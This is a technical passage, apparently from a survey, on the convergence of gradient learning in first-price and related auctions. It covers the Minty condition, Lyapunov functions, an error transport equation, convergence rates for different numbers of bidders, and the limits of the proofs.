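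They then measured the set as Ahunbay and Bichler had, by finding the member with the largest average squared distance from the continuous equilibrium. There are far too many allowed deviations to list, but an equivalent linear program covers them all with a manageable number of variables. For two bidders and a grid of 20 steps, it has about 45,000 variables and takes 20 seconds to solve. At 30 steps, it has 180,000 variables and takes 11 minutes. They went no further because the computations became slow and numerically unstable.

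For Beta(2,1), the largest squared distance fell roughly as 1/(10ξ), where ξ is the number of grid steps, so it was about 0.005 at 20 steps and 0.0033 at 30. The low-price BCCE with a weight of 5% has a squared distance of about 0.011 in the continuous auction, and a finer grid does not remove it. For the uniform prior, the distance rises and falls as steps are added because of the grid-alignment effect described earlier.

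The result concerns the average squared distance from equilibrium over all rounds. If that average is small, bids can be far from equilibrium in only a small share of rounds, because squared distances are never negative and so cannot cancel. An average of the strategies themselves would not guarantee this, since in matching pennies strategies far from equilibrium can average out to it. The learners may still cycle, as gradient learners do in Heymann's small auction with evenly split ties, but only within the set. If the trend continues, any swings on a fine grid must be small or rare.

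At the grid sizes that could be computed, bids can still be well away from equilibrium. A squared distance of 0.0033 would allow a bidder to alternate between slopes of 0.585 and 0.748 around the equilibrium slope of 2/3, bidding 12% too low and then 12% too high. The bidder's typical error would be 0.058. In the grid experiments with SODA, the typical error was often between 0.01 and 0.02, although those auctions had other priors and finer grids. Since the error is the square root of the squared distance, halving the error takes four times as many grid steps. If the trend held, 1,000 steps would reduce it to 0.01.

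Nobody has proved that the trend holds. For strictly concave priors, the earlier theorem applies, at least when bidders share a bid function, because every semicoarse equilibrium is also a BCCE. For other priors, the evidence consists of distances computed on grids of up to 30 steps.

The shrinkage also slows when F is very convex. Most bidders then have values close to the maximum, so the auction resembles one in which everyone knows the item is worth 1. In that limit, the semicoarse set stays large, while in a correlated equilibrium both bidders always make the same bid, one of the top three. Bürgermeister and colleagues suggest that an even smaller set may be needed in this case.

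The guarantee also covers fewer cases than the experiments do. It applies to projected gradient ascent on a table of bid probabilities, with exact payoffs for every bid. Bidders who estimate their gradients from sampled auctions should behave similarly if their steps are small, but Bürgermeister and colleagues leave the proof for later work. The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, which adjust weights instead of probabilities, or to the entropic version of SODA, which uses a different update rule, though both reach nearly the same bids. The computations use two bidders with the same prior. With different priors, there is usually no formula for the equilibrium from which to measure the distance.

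## Explanations from the motion of the bid function

Bürgermeister and colleagues narrow down where gradient learners can spend their time, whatever path they take. Other work follows the bid function as it changes. The usual conditions for convergence fail in the first-price auction, and a proof that does not need them appeared only in November 2026.

### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Write D[α](v) for the gradient at value v when every bidder uses the bid function α. For two bidders with uniform values, this is the expression from the first section:

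$$D[\alpha](v) = -v+\frac{v-\alpha(v)}{\alpha'(v)}.$$

An equilibrium α* solves a variational inequality. For every other admissible bid function α,

$$\int_0^1 D[\alpha^*](v)\,\big(\alpha(v)-\alpha^*(v)\big)\,dv \le 0.$$

In words, if everyone uses α*, a bidder gains nothing by moving slightly towards α. The inequality describes the gradient at the equilibrium only, so it cannot show whether bidders who start elsewhere will get there. Two stronger conditions concern the gradient everywhere. A game is monotone if, for every pair of bid functions α and β,

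$$\int_0^1 \big(D[\beta]-D[\alpha]\big)\big(\beta-\alpha\big)\,dv\le 0,$$

and it satisfies the Minty condition if, for every α,

$$\int_0^1 D[\alpha]\,\big(\alpha-\alpha^*\big)\,dv\le 0.$$

Both conditions have a simple meaning when bidders take very small steps. The first integral is half the rate at which the mean squared distance between α and β changes when both follow their gradients, so in a monotone game two groups of learners who start with different bid functions never move farther apart. The second integral is half the rate at which the mean squared distance to equilibrium changes, so under the Minty condition learners never move farther from the equilibrium. Monotonicity implies the Minty condition, because D[α*] is zero and α* can replace one of the two functions.

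For a single learner climbing a hill, monotonicity would mean that the hill is concave, while the Minty condition would mean only that the slope always points towards the peak. Standard gradient methods converge if the monotonicity inequality is strict whenever α and β differ, but may not otherwise. In matching pennies the corresponding sum is always zero, so the game is monotone, but gradient learners circle the equilibrium. Extragradient methods, which take a trial step and use the gradient there to make the real step, converge under the Minty condition.

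### The two auction formats compared

Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), checked these conditions for first-price and second-price auctions with symmetric bidders. They used continuous bid functions because discretization might itself cause violations on a grid. In one example on a grid, two bidders bid a quarter of their value and the gradient leads away from equilibrium, but with continuous bid functions the gradient at the same point is 2v, which leads straight towards it.

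In the second-price auction with two uniform bidders, a slightly higher bid changes only which auctions a bidder wins, so the gradient is (v − α)/α′. The equilibrium is α* = v, and the Minty integrand is

$$\frac{(v-\alpha)(\alpha-v)}{\alpha'}=-\frac{(v-\alpha)^2}{\alpha'},$$

which is never positive. The Minty condition therefore holds at every single value. For this auction, Bichler and colleagues adapt a convergence proof for an extragradient-type method. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, but every round requires solving another variational inequality.

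The second-price auction is still not monotone, because the gradient depends on the slope of the bid function as well as its height. Suppose that at a value of 0.5, one group bids 0.40 with slope 0.8 and another bids 0.42 with slope 0.1. The first group's gradient is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and the second's is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. The second group already bids more and also raises its bid faster, so the two bids move apart at this value. Bichler and colleagues construct a pair of bid functions for which contributions like this one outweigh the rest of the integral.

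The first-price auction fails the Minty condition too. The first section described bidders who bid 0.8 of their value up to a value of 0.5, after which their bids rise by only 0.2 per unit of value. Their bids are too high by 0.3v up to 0.5 and by 0.3(1 − v) above it. The gradient is −0.75v on the lower half and 3(v − 0.5) on the upper half, so the Minty integral is

$$\int_0^{1/2}(-0.75v)(0.3v)\,dv+\int_{1/2}^{1}3(v-0.5)\cdot 0.3(1-v)\,dv=-\frac{3}{320}+\frac{6}{320}=\frac{3}{320}.$$

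The mean squared distance from equilibrium is 0.0075 at this moment and grows at a rate of 0.019 per unit of learning time, which is the number of rounds multiplied by the step size. Since the Minty condition fails, so does monotonicity.

Starting close to equilibrium does not help. Bichler and colleagues give a sequence of violating bid functions that gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. In one of them, bidders bid half their value up to a value of 0.8. Their bids then rise with slope 0.8 up to a value of 0.9 and with slope 0.2 after that. No bid is more than 0.03 above equilibrium, but the integral is still positive, at 0.0014.

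They do prove that the equilibrium is the only solution of the variational inequality among uniformly increasing bid functions, meaning those whose slope stays above some positive number. Setting the gradient to zero at every value gives a differential equation whose only solution is the equilibrium. If gradient learners settle on a uniformly increasing bid function, they have therefore found the equilibrium, and there is no need to search for profitable deviations. The two other possibilities are that the bids cycle forever or that they settle on a function with a flat stretch, where the gradient formula divides by zero.

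### Bid functions made of a few straight pieces

The two-piece bid functions from the first section have one slope, b₁, for values up to one half and another, b₂, for higher values. Two bidders with uniform values use the same function, and the equilibrium is b₁ = b₂ = 0.5. The learning paths that Bichler and colleagues plotted bend where the Minty condition fails, but they all reach the equilibrium.

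The violating function above is the point (0.8, 0.2), where the gradient raises b₁ at a rate of 0.156 and b₂ at 0.125. The second slope is moving in the right direction, but the first is already too steep and rises to about 0.86 before it starts to fall.

In a longer version of this work, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, turned this observation into a proof. They looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falls along every learning path. The ordinary squared distance fails, but a weighted one works:

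$$10\left(b_1-\tfrac12\right)^2+26\left(b_2-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

At (0.8, 0.2) this equals 3.24 and falls at a rate of about 1.0, because the improvement in b₂ now outweighs the deterioration in b₁. The proof covers every starting point where both slopes are above a small minimum and no bid exceeds 1.

For three and four pieces, a computer search found suitable polynomials to within small numerical errors. Gradient ascent was also run with up to sixteen pieces, from 100 random starting points for each number of pieces and for up to 100,000 steps. The distance to equilibrium fell consistently, but very slowly when there were many pieces.

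In *Stability Beyond Minty* (2026), Bichler and Höhener applied the same kind of search to firms that compete on price. There too, the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The search produced a candidate Lyapunov function for all 243 versions of the model they tried, which had two to four straight pieces. In 111 of these versions, they had verified that the Minty condition fails. Results of this kind still cover only functions with a few slopes. A real bid function can have any shape, and the search becomes harder with every added piece.

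### How errors move

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener removed the restriction to a few pieces. Their starting point is an equation for the error y(t, v) = α(t, v) − v/2, the amount by which the bid at value v is too high at learning time t. When each bid follows its gradient,

$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial t}=-v+\frac{v-\alpha}{\alpha'}.$$

Substitute α = v/2 + y in the numerator and put everything over α′. Since α′ = ½ + y′, where y′ is the slope of the error across values, the numerator becomes −v/2 − vy′ + v/2 − y, and the two terms in v/2 cancel. What remains is

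$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial t}=-\frac{v}{\alpha'}\,y'-\frac{y}{\alpha'}.$$

The first term, transport, moves the pattern of errors towards higher values at speed v/α′, so errors travel fastest where the bid function is flat. The second term, damping, pulls every error towards zero. The table splits the gradient of the violating bid function into these two parts.

| Value | Bid | Equilibrium bid | Error | Transport | Damping | Total change per unit of time |
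|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.200 | 0.120 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.300 | 0.120 | +0.90 | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.075 | +1.13 | −0.38 | +0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.450 | 0.030 | +1.35 | −0.15 | +1.20 |

At values below 0.5, the error shrinks because smaller errors move in from lower values and because damping reduces it. Above 0.5, larger errors move in from the peak faster than damping can remove them. The peak spreads over a wider range of values, so the average squared error grows.

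The height of the peak still falls. At the top of a smooth peak y′ is zero, so transport contributes nothing, the slope of the bid function is exactly one half, and the error changes at the rate −2y. In the example, the largest error is 0.15 and falls at a rate of 0.30 as the peak moves to the right. The rate is also −2y at the lowest point of a negative error.

Multiplying the equation by v shows that, while the bid function stays smooth, the product v·y moves to higher values unchanged. An error of 0.06 at a value of 0.25 therefore shrinks to 0.03 by the time it reaches 0.5, and it leaves the range when it reaches the highest value. No new errors enter at the bottom, because a bidder with value zero always bids zero.

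### Turning this into a proof

The argument about the peak assumes a smooth bid function, but Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener give a smooth starting function, with slopes between 1/4 and 3/4, that develops a kink before learning time 1/200. Flat stretches are also a problem. The gradient formula divides by zero there, because a slightly higher bid would beat a whole group of rivals at once.

Their proof compares whole bid functions. Suppose one bid function starts below another at every value, and the two later touch at one point. There, both have the same bid and, if they are smooth, the same slope. The gradient depends only on the bid, the slope and the value, so both functions move at the same speed at that point and cannot cross. The proof then uses two barriers, the equilibrium plus a margin e(t) and the equilibrium minus e(t), cut off where bids would be negative or exceed the bidder's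 value. If the margin shrinks slowly enough, the learned bid function stays between the barriers and converges to the equilibrium as the margin goes to zero.

To make this work at kinks and flat stretches, they use viscosity solutions, a standard tool for equations whose solutions stop being smooth. At a kink, one tests the equation on smooth functions that touch the solution from above or below. Viscosity solutions also give the rule for flat stretches mentioned in the first section. Under this rule, if bidders start by bidding zero at every value, their bid function has slope 0.13 at time 0.01 and 0.40 at time 0.2. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener show that the rule is the limit of a grid algorithm that keeps the slope used in the gradient formula above a small floor. They do not claim that every way of breaking ties or estimating payoffs leads to the same path.

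The theorem applies to any continuous starting bid function that never falls as the value rises and never exceeds the value. From every such start, the current bids converge to the equilibrium (last-iterate convergence), and the largest error falls at every moment until it is zero. Bids at different values may adjust at different speeds, which affects how long convergence takes but not the limit.

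### Rates

The speed depends strongly on the number of bidders. If the density of values is never below f₋, the largest error E(t) satisfies

$$E(t)\le e^{-f_- t}\quad (n=2),\qquad E(t)\le\big(1+(n-2)f_-^{\,n-1}t\big)^{-1/(n-2)}\quad(n\ge3).$$

For uniform values f₋ is 1, and the guarantee gives these learning times:

| Bidders | Bound on the largest error | Time until it is 0.1 | Time until it is 0.01 |
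|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | e⁻ᵗ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(1 + t) | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | (1 + 3t)^(−1/3) | 333 | 333,000 |
| 10 | (1 + 8t)^(−1/8) | 12.5 million | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |

The slow rates do occur with three or more bidders, since from some starting points the largest error falls no faster than a constant times t^(−1/(n−2)). With many rivals, a bidder with a low value almost never wins, so its gradient is tiny. Near the equilibrium, the damping rate at a value of 0.2 is 2 with two bidders, 0.6 with three and about 0.00003 with ten.

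These persistent errors barely reduce the bidders' payoffs. With ten bidders, a bidder with value 0.2 wins about one auction in two million. A measure of average payoff would therefore look good long before the largest error became small. This also happened in the neural experiments with ten bidders.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener also bound the number of rounds their grid algorithm needs. With uniform values, two bidders need at most about 9,100 rounds to bring every bid on the grid within 0.01 of equilibrium. For three bidders the bound is 1.5 billion, partly because fine grids require very small steps. The neural networks came close to equilibrium within a few hundred iterations, but the bound has to hold for every starting point and for the bids at every value. On a fixed grid, the algorithm still converges with probability one when the bidders' gradient estimates have random errors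 that average to zero, provided the steps shrink suitably.

### Which auctions the proof covers

The proof works for a class of games that Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener call Möbius pricing games, which have two properties. First, when a bidder raises its bid but still beats the same rivals, the effect on its payoff can depend on its value but not on its bid. In a first-price auction, each extra cent lowers the expected payoff by one cent times the probability of winning. Second, the gain from beating one more rival must be linear in the bid. In a first-price auction this gain is v − b, and this linear term produces the damping.

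Several other models share these properties:

- pay-as-bid auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one
- generalized first-price auctions, where advertisers' bids determine their ad slots and each pays its own bid per click
- auctions with a reserve price or a random number of rivals
- Bertrand competition, in which the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, if the total quantity sold does not depend on the price
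- some auctions in which one bidder's information bears on another's value

The second property fails under risk aversion because the gain from winning is then a nonlinear function of v − b. It fails in a similar way in price competition when customers buy less at higher prices.

In an all-pay auction, a bidder who beats one more rival gains the full value of the item, whatever it bid. For two bidders with uniform values, the gradient is v/α′ − 1, the equilibrium bid is v²/2, and the error satisfies

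$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial t}=-\frac{y'}{\alpha'}.$$

In all-pay auctions, errors still travel to higher values and leave at the top, but without damping the highest peak does not shrink on the way, so the argument about the largest error fails. Learning may well converge anyway, as it did in the grid experiments. The vanishing-regret explanation is stronger for these auctions.

Even within the class, learning can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, because the gradient reflects only small changes. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener construct a pricing game with a parameter θ that affects what firms earn from large price changes but not the learning path, so the firms settle on the same prices whatever the value of θ. If θ exceeds 27/16, a firm with zero cost would earn more by switching to the price that a firm with cost 1/3 charges. This cannot happen in first-price auctions,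 because the point where learning stops is always the equilibrium.

The rates above also require values with a continuous density that is never zero. They therefore don't cover Heymann's cycling auction, where values are either 0 or 1. As stated, they don't cover normal distributions with long tails either.

The theorem does not directly cover neural networks. In the theorem, the bid at each value follows its own gradient, but a network's weights determine the bids at all values together, so a step that corrects the bid at 0.9 also shifts the bid at 0.2. SODA differs in another way, since it moves probability between fixed bids instead of moving the bids themselves. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener write that both methods would need a separate argument.

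The larger gap is that the theorem covers only symmetric self-play, not independent learning. When two bidders use different bid functions, the gradient for one depends on the slope of the other's function at the same bid. If bidder 1's function touches one of the barriers, its bid and slope there no longer determine which way it moves, because the rival's slope at that bid may differ, so the function might cross the barrier. The two bidders who learned separate slopes in the first section soon moved together, but nobody has proved the same for whole bid functions.
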